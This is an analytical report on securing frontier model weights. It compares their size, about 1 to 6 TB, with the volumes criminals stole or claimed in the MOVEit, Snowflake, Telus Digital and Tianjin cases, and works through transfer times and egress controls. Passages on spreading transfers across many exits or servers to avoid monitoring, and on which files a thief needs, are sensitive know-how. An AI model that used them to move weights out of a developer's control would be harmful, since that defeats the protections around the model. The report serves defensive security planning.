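# Data volumes stolen in criminal campaigns compared with the size of frontier model weights

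## What is being compared, and in what units

Since about 2019, criminal groups have made a business of copying companies' files and demanding money not to publish them. They often take hundreds of gigabytes and sometimes, at least by their own account, many terabytes. Frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day, consist largely of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which also takes up on the order of a terabyte. A group that can steal a terabyte of contracts and e-mail could in principle steal a terabyte of weights. Yet RAND (2024), a US research organisation that studied how AI companies could protect their models, assumed that the size of frontier models makes their theft "easier to monitor or prevent". Whether that holds against criminals depends on how much they have actually taken, from whom, and how fast.

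### Weights, and why a copy is enough

A model's weights are the numbers that its developer gradually adjusts during training, using large amounts of data, to improve the model's outputs. California's law on frontier models, which Counsel Stack reproduces, defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that "helps determine how inputs are transformed into outputs". Frontier models have hundreds of billions to trillions of these parameters.

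The size of a model's weight files depends on the number of parameters and their precision, which is the number of bits each one takes up, commonly 16, 8 or 4. A model with one trillion parameters therefore needs 2 terabytes (TB) at 16 bits and half a terabyte at 4 bits. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"* quotes a 2024 statement in which OpenAI describes weights as "sequences of numbers stored in a file or series of files". Large models are usually stored as a series. According to Hugging Face's *Instantiate a big model*, the widely used Transformers software automatically splits any saved model larger than 10 gigabytes (GB) into smaller pieces. On disk, a frontier model therefore looks like a folder of many files, which a thief can send out one at a time.

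Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the main expense, which is training the model. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. According to RAND, a thief with the weights needs only two other things. One is computing power to run the model, which RAND put in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The other is the architecture, which specifies how the weights fit together. It is small enough for an engineer to memorize, many employees need to know it, and a thief might work it out from the structure of the weights.

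Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for download, show what this means in practice. One of them, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters. vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a guide from the makers of a free program for running models, lists the software and hardware the model needs. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* describes how an outside user got it working on two machines with eight Nvidia H200 processors each. The first program the user tried had a memory bug on that hardware, but a second one worked. A copy is therefore enough for someone who has a small cluster of data-centre machines and can work through software problems, but not for someone with only a laptop. Stolen weights might well be harder to run than published ones, since they come without instructions and may be in a format that only the developer's own software can read.

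A developer cannot take back a stolen copy of its model weights. The US telecommunications agency NTIA says that developers who publish weights give up control over what users do and cannot rescind access. Theft has the same effect without the developer's consent. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warns that whoever obtains the weights could use a model without the protections that the company builds around it. The main qualification is that stolen weights may be encrypted. OpenAI's 2024 proposals would keep weights encrypted until they reach the processor that runs them, so a thief who copied only the encrypted file would also need the keys.

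### Exfiltration, egress and extortion

Exfiltration is the "unauthorized transfer of information from a system", a definition that OpenSSF's *Exfiltration* (2025) takes from NIST, the US standards institute. Egress is broader and covers all data leaving a network or computing environment. Most of it is legitimate, such as answers to customers, backups and files for business partners. Exfiltration over a network is also egress, and defenders have difficulty distinguishing it from legitimate egress.

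Egress monitoring means watching outgoing traffic for unusual volumes or destinations, and it helps only if a person or program responds to the alarm in time. An egress limit caps how much data may leave in a given period, which slows a theft even if nobody has noticed it. Anthropic combined the two when it launched Claude Opus 4 in 2025. It restricted the flow of data out of the environments that hold its weights, so that a large transfer would either take a long time or use an unusual amount of bandwidth, which its systems could detect and block. The company called these controls preliminary. Neither measure stops an employee from carrying a hard drive out of the building, which is why OpenAI's proposals also included a ban on storage media in data centres.

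The criminals in this comparison mostly practise extortion. Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that the victim has to pay for the key. The *#StopRansomware Guide*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes how attackers also began to copy the files and threaten to publish them. It calls the combination double extortion, and adds that some attackers now skip the encryption and rely on the threat alone. A group called Maze started double extortion in November 2019. The intruders usually get into the network, look for sensitive files, and copy them to their own server. They may then encrypt the originals before sending a demand. If the victim refuses, the group names it on a leak site, a website where the group lists victims and publishes their data.

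Better backups have pushed ransomware groups towards data theft. According to ThaiCERT's *Ransomware Trends in 2026 Shift Toward Data Extortion Without File Encryption* (2026), the share of victims who pay fell from 76% in 2019 to 28% in 2026, and groups responded by relying on the threat of a harmful leak. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a gang that also harasses executives and their families and tips off journalists and regulators. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026) counted 2,122 victims on leak sites in the first quarter of 2026.

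An extortionist does not need to steal a particular amount of data. A few gigabytes of medical files may frighten a hospital more than a terabyte of old invoices. If the connection breaks halfway, the extortionist can still threaten the victim with half the files, whereas half of a model's weights are of little use to anyone. Document thefts therefore show how much data criminals can move, but the thieves rarely needed to take a complete set.

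### How long a transfer takes

Storage comes in bytes and network speed in bits per second, and a byte is eight bits. The time for a transfer is therefore

seconds = 8 × bytes ÷ (bits per second)

A terabyte here is 10^12 bytes, which is 1,000 GB or 8 × 10^12 bits. A link of 1 gigabit per second (Gbit/s), or 10^9 bits per second, transfers a terabyte in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. Transfer time is the volume divided by the speed.

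| Link speed | 100 GB | 1 TB | 10 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Mbit/s | 2.2 hours | 22 hours | 9.3 days |
| 1 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | 2.2 hours | 22 hours |
| 10 Gbit/s | 80 seconds | 13 minutes | 2.2 hours |

The most common mistake is forgetting the factor of eight between bits and bytes. Someone who reads 1 Gbit/s as one gigabyte per second will expect a terabyte to transfer in 17 minutes. Some software also counts a terabyte in powers of two, which makes it about 10% larger, but that difference is too small to affect this comparison.

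These are best-case times for the thief, which assume that he has the whole link to himself, his server can receive at the same speed, and nobody interrupts him. Investigators can also use the formula to calculate the average speed of a theft from its size and duration. If a terabyte left in one day, the average speed was about 93 Mbit/s, regardless of the line's capacity.

### How good the evidence for a stolen volume is

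Reported volumes of stolen data vary widely in reliability. The best evidence is a figure that the victim or a court has confirmed. A company has reasons to understate the figure, but it risks penalties if it misleads a court or regulator.

Other figures come from measuring what the thieves published. Anyone who downloads the files can add up their sizes, and the total is normally a minimum, because a group may hold back part of what it took. Someone also has to open the files to check that they are real. A group called 0APT named almost 200 victims within a few weeks of appearing in January 2026, and offered far larger downloads than one would expect. Computer Weekly's *0APT ransomware crew makes embarrassing splash* (2026) quotes researchers who found that these were mostly random data disguised as archives and documents. Some of the victims did not exist, and the name of one seems to have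 come from the Superman comics. Thieves also often compress files before sending them, so a published size may refer to the archive or to its larger contents.

Investigators' estimates generally rank lower, although they can cover data that never appeared on a leak site. They rely on logs of file access and outbound traffic, which are often missing. In *Deception in Double Extortion Ransomware Attacks*, Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2023) examined 452 attacks known to the Dutch police or to an incident response company. In 50.4% of them, they could not establish even in hindsight whether any data had been taken, let alone how much. Meurs, Cartwright and Cartwright identify misconfigured monitoring as one cause in *Double-sided Information Asymmetry in Double Extortion Ransomware*.

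The weakest evidence is a volume claimed by the thieves and not confirmed by the victim, investigators or a published copy of the data. In the Dutch cases, the average opening ransom demand was about €2.96 million when data had been stolen and about €0.47 million when it had not. Part of that gap may reflect the victims, since attackers base their demands on a company's revenue and may steal more often from rich companies, but it still gives criminals a strong reason to claim a theft. A round number of terabytes gives the victim nothing to check, while proof can make payment less likely. One victim in the study received a list of the stolen files, decided that they did not matter, and refused to pay.

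In June 2024, the ransomware group LockBit claimed to have stolen about 33 TB of data from the US Federal Reserve. The volume was plausible, since a 1 Gbit/s link could carry that much in about three days. But when the deadline passed and LockBit published its data, researchers found that the files belonged to a single commercial bank, Evolve Bank & Trust, according to TechTarget's *LockBit claim about hacking U.S. Federal Reserve fizzles*.

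Victims could settle many of these doubts, but they usually report the number of customers or records affected, not the number of bytes stolen. Breach notices are meant to help the people whose data was taken, and a byte count would not help them. CISA's guide advises companies to tell those people what type of information the breach exposed and what they can do about it. A record count can't be converted to bytes at a fixed rate, because records vary in size. A million records of one kilobyte each, about the length of a short form, come to 1 GB, while a million scanned documents of one megabyte each come to 1 TB.

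### Campaign, victim and link

News reports often give the total for a campaign, meaning everything that a group took from all its victims in a series of related attacks. Even an accurate total can mislead, because it can be huge without any large single theft. Suppose that a group exploits one flaw in a popular product and takes 10 GB from each of 1,000 companies. The campaign total is 10 TB, but the group never had to move more than 10 GB out of any one company, which takes 80 seconds at 1 Gbit/s.

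Totals across several groups can also count the same theft twice. Bitdefender, a security company, gives the example of Hunters International, which renamed itself World Leaks, so a victim on both lists suffered only one theft. Fabricated claims also inflate the count. According to SecurityBrief UK, the security firm ReliaQuest left 253 posts by 0APT out of most of its statistics for that reason.

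The amount taken from one victim is a much closer comparison to the theft of model weights, because the thief needs a complete model from a single developer. If criminals have repeatedly taken a terabyte or more from a single company, they can steal that much data, at least from companies with ordinary defences.

To judge those defences, the amount sent through each network link is more useful than the total stolen. A large company may have dozens of offices and cloud accounts, each with its own internet connection, and a thief who takes 100 GB through each of ten connections has stolen a terabyte. Egress limits and monitoring usually work on particular exits, so the speed and duration of the traffic at each exit determine whether a cap would have limited the transfer or an alarm would have gone off. Case reports seldom give figures for each exit. The protection of weights depends heavily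 on how many exits the developer has left open and whether anyone adds up the traffic across all of them, because ten exits at 100 Mbit/s carry as much as one at 1 Gbit/s.

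## How large frontier weight files are

Two numbers determine the size of a weight file, the parameter count and the precision:

file size in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 2.8 trillion parameters, such as Kimi K3, takes up 5.6 TB at 16 bits per parameter, 2.8 TB at 8 bits and 1.4 TB at 4 bits. Developers often train at a higher precision and then round the weights to fewer bits for everyday use, because a smaller model fits on fewer processors and runs faster. This rounding, called quantization, usually reduces accuracy somewhat, but a developer can limit the loss by simulating the rounding during training so that the model adapts to it. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3, did this from the first stage of fine-tuning onward, so its 4-bit release is the full product rather than a cut-down copy.

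Precision can affect file size as much as the parameter count does. GLM-5.1, another Chinese open-weight model, has 754 billion parameters, about a quarter as many as Kimi K3. At 16 bits per parameter, it would take up 1.5 TB, roughly the same as Kimi K3 at 4 bits.

### Published model files

Open-weight models make it possible to check the formula against real files. Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish their models, hosts a copy of Kimi K3 that totals 1.56 TB in 118 files. The weights are in 96 files, most about 17 GB each, and the rest are small files such as the licence and settings. *Kimi-K3 GGUF* (2026), a volunteer's page on Hugging Face, describes a compressed version made from an original of the same size.

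Amazon's Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter model released in late 2026, is the clearest example of how precision affects file size, because Amazon published it at three precisions. eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo* lists the downloads as 2.22 TB at 16 bits, 1.17 TB at 8 bits and 626 GB at 4 bits.

DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro*. SemiAnalysis, an AI hardware research firm, says most of the model is at 4-bit precision and most of the rest is at 8-bit. *Massive Scale and Efficiency Architecture*, a short online summary of the release, gives download sizes of 865 GB for V4 Pro and 160 GB for the smaller V4 Flash. The summary is a weaker source than a file listing, but both figures fit the formula.

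The French developer Mistral has also published the weights of its largest model, Mistral Large 4. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported the release on 29 October, after three weeks of extra training. The table's download size for Mistral Large 4 is calculated, while the others are reported figures.

| Model | Parameters | Precision | Size by formula | Download size |
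|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 4-bit | 1.40 TB | 1.56 TB |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | mostly 4-bit, some 8-bit | 0.80 TB at 4 bits | 0.87 TB |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 16-bit | 2.20 TB | 2.22 TB |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 8-bit | 1.10 TB | 1.17 TB |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 4-bit | 0.55 TB | 0.63 TB |
| Mistral Large 4 | about 1 trillion | any of the three | 0.5 to 2 TB | calculated only |
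| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | mostly 4-bit, some 8-bit | 0.14 TB at 4 bits | 0.16 TB |

The formula is almost exact at 16 bits, but the actual download is 6% larger than the formula gives for Ergo at 8 bits, and 8% to 14% larger for the 4-bit models. One reason is that MXFP4, the 4-bit format in Kimi K3 and Ergo, puts the numbers in blocks of 32 and adds an 8-bit scaling factor to each block, which comes to an extra quarter of a bit per parameter. Developers also tend to keep the most sensitive parts of a model at higher precision. Kimi K3 averages about 4.5 bits per parameter, so adding about a tenth to the formula's result gives a better estimate of a 4-bit file's size.

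Open-weight models did not get much larger in the autumn. Moonshot released a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in early November, and *2.8 Trillion Parameters And No Partnership Label* (Hermes, 2026) gives it the same 2.8 trillion parameters. An AI program writes the Hermes blog, so this count deserves less trust than one from a model page. If the count is right and Moonshot kept the same precision, the new files are also about 1.6 TB.

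### What is known about closed models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the exact sizes of their frontier models. The best evidence about any of them comes from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), which describes the company's egress limits as a defence against the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights".

Anthropic knows how large its files are, and the phrase most naturally means that a single model takes up at least 2 TB. That would mean at least one trillion parameters at 16 bits, two trillion at 8 bits or four trillion at 4 bits. However, the phrase is only a passing description. The controls cover several models, including Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, and Anthropic does not say which of them it had in mind, or whether it means the version that serves customers or a larger one at higher precision.

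Elon Musk has said that his company xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 models have 3 trillion parameters and that Grok 5 will have 6 trillion. Musk is in a position to know, but he has a commercial reason to make his models sound large, and nobody outside the company can check the counts against a file. The size of the files depends on how many bits are used to store each parameter. Three trillion parameters take up 1.5 TB at 4 bits, 3 TB at 8 bits and 6 TB at 16 bits, and 6 trillion take up twice as much.

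Outside estimates put frontier models at about 1 TB to 10 TB. These estimates are the weakest evidence and are not independent of the rest, because the people who make them often start from Musk's counts and Anthropic's phrase. A model's size is also hard to infer from its price or speed, which depend heavily on how much of the model is active at a time. In most of the large models here, that is a small fraction of the whole.

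### Why a thief needs the whole model

Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 and Ergo are all mixture-of-experts models. Most of the parameters in such a model belong to separate blocks called experts, and a small component called a router selects a few experts for each token. According to Moonshot's model card on Hugging Face, Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, or about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters (less than 4%). At 4 bits each, those active parameters would take up about 52 GB.

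A thief can't simply take those 52 GB, because the router makes a new choice for every token, and does so separately in nearly every layer of the model. Suppose that all experts in a layer are equally likely to be chosen. The probability that a particular expert remains unused after *n* tokens is then

(1 − 16/896)^*n*

If a router chose experts at random, fewer than 0.5% of them would still be unused after 300 tokens, or a few paragraphs of text. Even a short answer would therefore draw on nearly every expert. Real routers use some experts more than others, and some experts matter mainly for certain subjects or languages, so thieves might leave out those they don't need and accept a worse model. But to identify them, they would first have to run the complete model or obtain the developer's records of its use.

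Half of a model's weights are nearly worthless, unlike half of a customer database, because each layer works on the output of the one before it. The file sizes of Kimi K3 suggest that each of the large files holds roughly one of the model's 93 layers. If a file is missing, the usual software stops with an error. A skilled thief might bridge a gap of one or two layers and repair some of the damage with further training, but could not do much with only half of the layers.

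A partial copy has some value if the thief can come back for the rest. Developers seldom change the weights of a finished model, so a thief who loses the connection after copying 60 of the 96 files can fetch the other 36 a week later or through a different network exit. He loses that chance if the developer notices the first attempt and closes the route. An extortion group could also use a single 17 GB file to prove that it had broken in, which might embarrass the company but would not give anyone a working model.

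### Checkpoints and smaller versions

Developers also store much larger files that a thief does not need. During training they regularly save a checkpoint, from which they can resume if a machine fails. Besides the weights, a full checkpoint contains the optimizer state, meaning the extra numbers that the training method uses to decide how to adjust each parameter. Adam, a widely used method, keeps two running averages for every parameter. If the developer saves both averages and a master copy of the parameter at 32 bits each, the checkpoint needs 12 bytes per parameter:

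2.8 × 10^12 parameters × 12 bytes = 33.6 TB

That is six times the size of the same model at 16 bits and more than 20 times the size of the Kimi K3 download. Other training methods keep only one average, and some developers save the averages at lower precision, so a real checkpoint may be much smaller. It would still normally be several times the size of the copy that runs the model.

Only someone resuming the original training run exactly where it stopped would need the optimizer state. A criminal group that wants to use the model, sell access to it or remove its safety training needs only the weights, since fine-tuning can start with a new optimizer state. The relevant figure for theft is therefore the size of one runnable copy, even if the developer stores many checkpoints of tens of terabytes each.

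If a developer keeps the same model at several precisions, a thief will probably prefer the smallest version that works well. Ergo's 4-bit files are less than a third the size of its 16-bit files. A thief could also shrink the files further before sending them. The volunteer behind the Hugging Face page cut Kimi K3 to 0.93 TB, at 2.67 bits per parameter.

Many developers also sell smaller, cheaper models, which are easier to steal. DeepSeek V4 Flash is less than a fifth of the size of V4 Pro. Mistral Small 4, with 119 billion parameters, is 242 GB (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Mistral Small 4*). It is larger than V4 Flash despite having fewer than half as many parameters, because its file averages about 16 bits per parameter.

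Smaller models may also have weaker protection. Anthropic applies its stricter security tier, ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 but does not require it for Haiku 4.5, which is less capable and presumably smaller. But a thief has less to gain from a small closed model, which is worth stealing only if it does something that free downloadable models such as V4 Flash and Mistral Small 4 cannot.

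### A range for late 2026

One runnable copy of a frontier model in late 2026 is probably 1 to 6 TB, and most likely 2 to 3 TB.

The lower end corresponds to a model with a little under two trillion parameters at 4 bits. DeepSeek V4 Pro is slightly below it and Kimi K3 is above it. A closed frontier model could be smaller than 1 TB if its developer got the same ability from far fewer parameters, but Anthropic's phrase is evidence against this. The upper end corresponds to 6 trillion parameters, Musk's figure for Grok 5, at 8 bits, or to 3 trillion at 16 bits. A larger copy would require either more than 6 trillion parameters or a developer willing to pay for the extra hardware needed to run a very large model at 16 bits.

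The estimate of 2 to 3 TB is the range where Anthropic's phrase overlaps with Musk's parameter count for Grok 4, assuming 8 bits per parameter. It is uncertain because neither Anthropic nor Musk has disclosed the precision. If Anthropic was describing a 16-bit master copy of, say, 3 TB, but serves customers from a 4-bit version, the copy a thief would want is well under 1 TB.

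## Data taken in MOVEit, Snowflake and two larger claimed thefts

A frontier model of 2 to 3 TB is small compared with the totals that news reports give for the largest recent data thefts. Thieves claim to have taken at least 700 TB from the Canadian company Telus and more than 10,000 TB from a Chinese supercomputing centre, but they are the only source for these figures. The totals for the older MOVEit and Snowflake thefts are somewhat better supported, but each combines data from many victims.

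### MOVEit

In May 2023, the ransomware group Cl0p broke into servers running MOVEit Transfer, a program that companies use to send each other large files, such as payrolls. It was the third of five campaigns that Cl0p has run on the same plan, according to *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* by Coveware, which handles extortion cases for victims. The group buys a zero-day exploit, a way to attack a flaw unknown to the software's maker, for a popular file-transfer or storage product. It breaks into as many installations as it can before anyone notices and copies as much data as it can from each, without encrypting anything. Then it demands money from every organization whose data it holds.

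A MOVEit server has to be reachable from the internet so that business partners can collect their files. According to Flare's *MOVEit Repackaged and Recycled*, Cl0p used the flaw to install a small program called LemurLoot, which looked like one of the server's own web files and let the group extract the data. The stolen files therefore left through a server meant for sending files out. Many victims did not run the server themselves. Computer Weekly reports that the BBC, Boots and British Airways lost data through Zellis, a payroll company that used MOVEit. They could hardly have noticed the theft in their own outgoing traffic, since the data had left their networks when they gave it to Zellis.

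Cl0p probably had access to most servers for days rather than months, because the attacks became known at the end of May and MOVEit's maker, Progress, released a patch at about the same time. The extortion took much longer. Cl0p gave victims until 14 June to pay and published data in batches over the summer.

Victim counts rose as more companies came forward. The security firm Resecurity knew of 963 organizations by 23 August 2023, and Coveware later put the number at 2,000 to 3,000, including those that lost data through a supplier. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, quotes a CISA estimate of 8,000 organizations worldwide, but that figure covers all victims of the criminals behind Cl0p, not only those of MOVEit. A single organization could account for many people. In November 2024, Amazon confirmed a leak of data on more than two million of its employees,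 which would come to only about 2 GB at one kilobyte per person.

The best figure in bytes comes from the files Cl0p published. On 14 and 15 August 2023, the group released nearly a terabyte of files that it said it had stolen from 16 victims, according to Resecurity's count in SecurityWeek. The victims included Siemens Energy, the IT company Cognizant and the University of California, Los Angeles. The average was about 60 GB per victim, which would take eight minutes to send at 1 Gbit/s. SecurityWeek writes the unit as "Tb", which strictly means terabits, an eighth as much data, but terabytes are much more likely because people almost always give file sizes in bytes.

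The MOVEit campaign as a whole was "terabyte-scale", as news reports often say, but the files Cl0p published from these 16 victims total less than a terabyte. The published archives therefore don't show that Cl0p took a terabyte from any one organization, though it may have kept some files back, and another victim may have lost more.

There is no reliable total for the campaign either. Unit 42 tracked hundreds of separate downloads and wrote of "terabytes upon terabytes", but did not add up the sizes. If 300 victims lost 60 GB each, the total would be 18 TB. The same 60 GB for each of Coveware's 2,000 to 3,000 organizations would give 120 to 180 TB, but that is too high because many of them lost a small share of the files on one supplier's server. The published archives also leave out any victims who paid to keep their data private, although Coveware estimates that only about 2.5% did. Many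 victims could work out which data Cl0p had taken, so some probably know the volume, but they had no duty to publish it.

Cl0p had more trouble distributing the data than stealing it. Its leak site was on Tor, a network that hides a server's location but slows downloads. Unit 42 says a 128 GB file could take days or even weeks to download there. If it took one week, the average speed was about 1.7 Mbit/s, and a 2.5 TB model would take more than four months at that speed. From 15 August, Cl0p switched to torrents, in which downloaders also share pieces of the file with each other. Unit 42 traced the original copies to five likely servers, three of them on one network in Moscow. A handful of rented servers was therefore enough to start distributing the files of hundreds of companies, and a group that wanted to spread a stolen model could do the same.

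### Snowflake customers

In the spring of 2024, a group stole data from customers of Snowflake, a cloud service where companies store and analyse very large tables of data. Mandiant, an incident response firm owned by Google Cloud, tracks the group as UNC5537. CyberScoop's *As many as 165 companies potentially exposed in Snowflake-related attacks* describes it as a small group focused on extortion, perhaps based in North America, with at least one collaborator in Turkey.

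In every case Mandiant handled, UNC5537 logged in with a customer's stolen user name and password and did not need to break into Snowflake itself. Malware had taken these credentials from computers outside Snowflake, as SecurityWeek's *Snowflake Attacks* explains, and some of the passwords were several years old. According to teiss' *Cyberattacks on Snowflake customers more widespread than initially believed*, the accounts also lacked multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Anyone who logs in to such an account can run a query and download the result, so the thieves looked like customers downloading their own data.

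The earliest evidence of the campaign dates from 14 April 2024. On 19 April, Mandiant began investigating a set of stolen data without knowing where it came from. By 14 May it had identified several Snowflake customers among the victims, and on 22 May the two companies notified the police. The campaign ran for at least a month before Mandiant connected the thefts to Snowflake, but the theft from any one victim may have taken only hours.

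Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Breaches Snowflake Customers, Victims Extorted* reports that 165 organizations received a warning that they were potentially exposed. The warning means only that the thieves might have had access to an account, though some news reports count all 165 as victims of theft. The organizations known to have lost data include the ticket seller Ticketmaster, Santander bank and the car parts chain Advance Auto Parts.

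The thieves stated volumes for two of these companies when they offered the data on criminal forums: about 1.3 TB from Ticketmaster and about 3 TB from Advance Auto Parts. These are claims made to advertise the data. If they are accurate, each theft was on the scale of a frontier model. Transferring 3 TB takes 6.7 hours at 1 Gbit/s. Spreading the transfer evenly over the 38 days from 14 April to 22 May would require about 7 Mbit/s, less than many home internet connections can send.

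If the thieves compressed the files first, they had much less to send. Tables of names, addresses and orders are highly repetitive and often compress to a fifth of their size or less, so 3 TB might leave as a few hundred gigabytes. Model weights contain far less repetition, particularly at 4 bits, so someone stealing a 2 TB model has to send close to 2 TB unless they reduce its precision.

By November 2024, police had arrested a Canadian suspect in the Snowflake thefts, and US prosecutors had accused the hackers of extorting $2.5 million from three victims, according to a list of the group's activities by ETDA, Thailand's agency for electronic transactions. The alleged sum doesn't measure how much data the thieves held. A company might pay to suppress a few gigabytes of sensitive records, and most Snowflake victims refused to negotiate, according to Coveware.

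Snowflake is a closer parallel to the theft of model weights than MOVEit is. A Snowflake customer's account can hold many terabytes in one place, and a thief with one working password can reach all of it. A MOVEit server usually holds only the files that a company has recently exchanged with its partners. However, the Snowflake case lacks a measured volume for even one victim.

### Telus Digital

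Telus Digital, a subsidiary of the Canadian telephone company Telus, does outsourced work for other businesses, such as answering customer calls and moderating online content. On 12 March 2026, Telus Digital confirmed that intruders had accessed some of its systems. The extortion group ShinyHunters claimed responsibility.

ShinyHunters gave the fullest account of the method to the news site BleepingComputer. *Хакеры утверждают, что похитили у Telus Digital более петабайта данных* (2026), an article in the Russian security magazine Xakep, summarizes it. The group said it had found passwords for Telus's Google Cloud account among data from an earlier hack, in which thieves took customer service records from 760 companies. It used them to get into a large database in BigQuery, Google's counterpart to Snowflake. The group said it then searched the data with TruffleHog, a free program that finds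 passwords and access keys, and used what it found to enter more of Telus's systems and download more data.

ShinyHunters says the theft lasted several months. BleepingComputer had heard of a break-in by January 2026 but got no answer from Telus at the time. ShinyHunters says it began its extortion in February and that Telus did not reply. TechRadar's *Telus Digital confirms breach* puts the demand at $65 million and reports that the company has confirmed losing sensitive customer data.

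Telus's systems held data belonging to many other companies. Reuters' *Telus says it is investigating hack of its systems* reports that the samples the thieves supplied concern at least two dozen of them and include call recordings, personal information, source code and FBI background checks. ShinyHunters gave BleepingComputer the names of 28 companies, which the site did not publish because it could not confirm that they had lost data.

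Reports differ on how much data ShinyHunters claimed to have taken from Telus. The group told Reuters that it had taken at least 700 TB, while other outlets reported nearly a petabyte (1,000 TB). Xakep reported more than a petabyte in its headline but slightly less than one in the article. ThaiCERT's *ShinyHunters Claims Theft of Up to 1 Petabyte of Data from Telus* (2026) gives the whole range and notes that Telus has not confirmed any volume. Reuters did not verify that the samples were genuine.

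Call recordings make the claim more plausible than it would be for documents alone. At 64 kilobits per second, the traditional quality of a telephone line, an hour of speech takes 28.8 MB, so 700 TB could hold about 24 million hours. That is roughly a year of calls for 16,000 call-centre workers who each spend 1,500 hours on the telephone. A large outsourcing company could well have that much in storage, particularly if it keeps recordings for several years, but this doesn't show that anyone copied all of it.

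A theft on this scale should also have raised Telus's cloud bill, because cloud providers generally charge customers for data that leaves the cloud. At 8 cents per gigabyte, for example, 700 TB would add $56,000. Telus may have checked its invoices and traffic records for the months in question, but it has not published a result. A large company might not notice an extra $56,000 spread over several months. The thieves may also have copied some of the data to another account with the same provider, which can cost less and would not use Telus's own internet connection.

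*Telus customers report receiving warnings about a security incident* (Silvestre, 2026) describes a more recent e-mail in which Telus told some customers that intruders had used stolen passwords to enter their accounts between February 2025 and June 2026. The dates overlap with the theft from Telus Digital, but the e-mail concerns individual customer accounts and efforts to lure people to competitors, and there is no evidence that the two incidents are connected.

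### The Tianjin supercomputing centre

The largest claim is that more than 10 PB was taken from the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin, a state-run facility where more than 6,000 clients, including defence organizations, run calculations too large for their own computers. A seller calling himself airborneshark1 offered the data on a criminal forum on 4 February 2026, according to the timeline in Fliegerfaust's *Tianjin supercomputer breach 10PB claim*. Two days later, an account named FlamingChina posted samples on Telegram. It is unclear whether one person or a group is behind the two names.

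Yee reported the case for CNN in April in *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China's supercomputers*. Someone who claimed to be the attacker had told Marc Hofer, a security researcher, that he got in through a compromised VPN, a service that lets outside users connect to a private network. He said he then spent about six months extracting and storing the data with a botnet, a network of automated programs. CNN could not verify any of this.

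Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security company SentinelOne, told CNN that such a large transfer might have gone unnoticed because the attacker seems to have sent a little of the data to each of many servers. Defenders are less likely to notice many small flows than one large one. Cary did not think the technique was especially clever. If he is right, the theft required patience and a lot of storage, but no rare skill.

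Cary and Hofer both examined the samples, which included documents marked "secret" in Chinese, technical files, and simulations and images of weapons. Cary said they were what he would expect from the centre, partly because they came from such a wide range of clients. The samples are reasonable evidence that someone obtained real files from the centre or its users, but almost no evidence of how much was taken. A 10 GB sample would be a millionth of the claimed 10 PB, and someone who had stolen only 50 GB could publish the same sample.

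Hofer later found some support for the volume the seller claimed. *NSCC hack update*, a post on his blog NetAskari, describes screenshots of the botnet's storage, which appeared to hold about that much data. Hofer thought the operation was more likely real than fake, but he had seen no new files and warned that the screenshots were not conclusive. Screenshots are easy to alter, and even a genuine one shows that the disks are full but not what is on them.

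PC Gamer's *Hackers claim they've breached a Chinese supercomputer* (2026) reports that several security researchers doubt the leak is genuine. As of 9 April, nobody had published the full collection or checked it independently, according to The Sunday Guardian's *China supercomputing centre breach exposes vast trove of defence research data* (2026).

A buyer could not easily check the claimed 10 PB either. *China's massive data leak of military secrets*, Hofer's article in NetAskari, says the seller first asked $3,000 just to show the list of data sets. CNN reported a price of hundreds of thousands of dollars for everything. Downloading 10 PB would take 93 days at 10 Gbit/s and fill 500 hard drives of 20 TB each. If the price were $300,000, the data would cost $30 per terabyte, not much different from the cost of the empty drives. The price may be low because much of the collection is bulky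 simulation output that few people want. It would also make sense if the seller has far less than he claims and does not expect anyone to ask for all of it.

Hofer told CNN that probably only state intelligence services could work through so much material. Model weights are different because nobody has to read them.

### The claims as sustained rates

At 1 Gbit/s, 700 TB takes 65 days and 1 PB takes 93 days. ShinyHunters' "several months" is therefore enough time to move the claimed volume over one ordinary business connection, if the thieves could use most of its capacity day and night. The Tianjin claim would need a much faster connection, which a national supercomputing centre probably has. The table gives the average rate for each claim, taking "several months" to mean 90 to 180 days. The last column shows how long a 2.5 TB model would take at the same rate.

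| Claim | Duration | Average rate | Time for a 2.5 TB model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telus Digital, 700 TB | 90 days | 0.72 Gbit/s | 7.7 hours |
| Telus Digital, 700 TB | 180 days | 0.36 Gbit/s | 15 hours |
| Telus Digital, 1 PB | 90 days | 1.03 Gbit/s | 5.4 hours |
| Telus Digital, 1 PB | 180 days | 0.51 Gbit/s | 11 hours |
| Tianjin, 10 PB | 180 days | 5.1 Gbit/s | 65 minutes |

None of these rates is technically implausible, but it is harder to believe that nobody noticed for so long. At the claimed rate, about 56 TB would have left the Tianjin centre every day for six months. Divided among 6,000 clients, that is about 9 GB per client per day, which might not stand out if many of them regularly downloaded the results of large simulations. At Telus Digital, the daily volume would have been between 4 and 11 TB.

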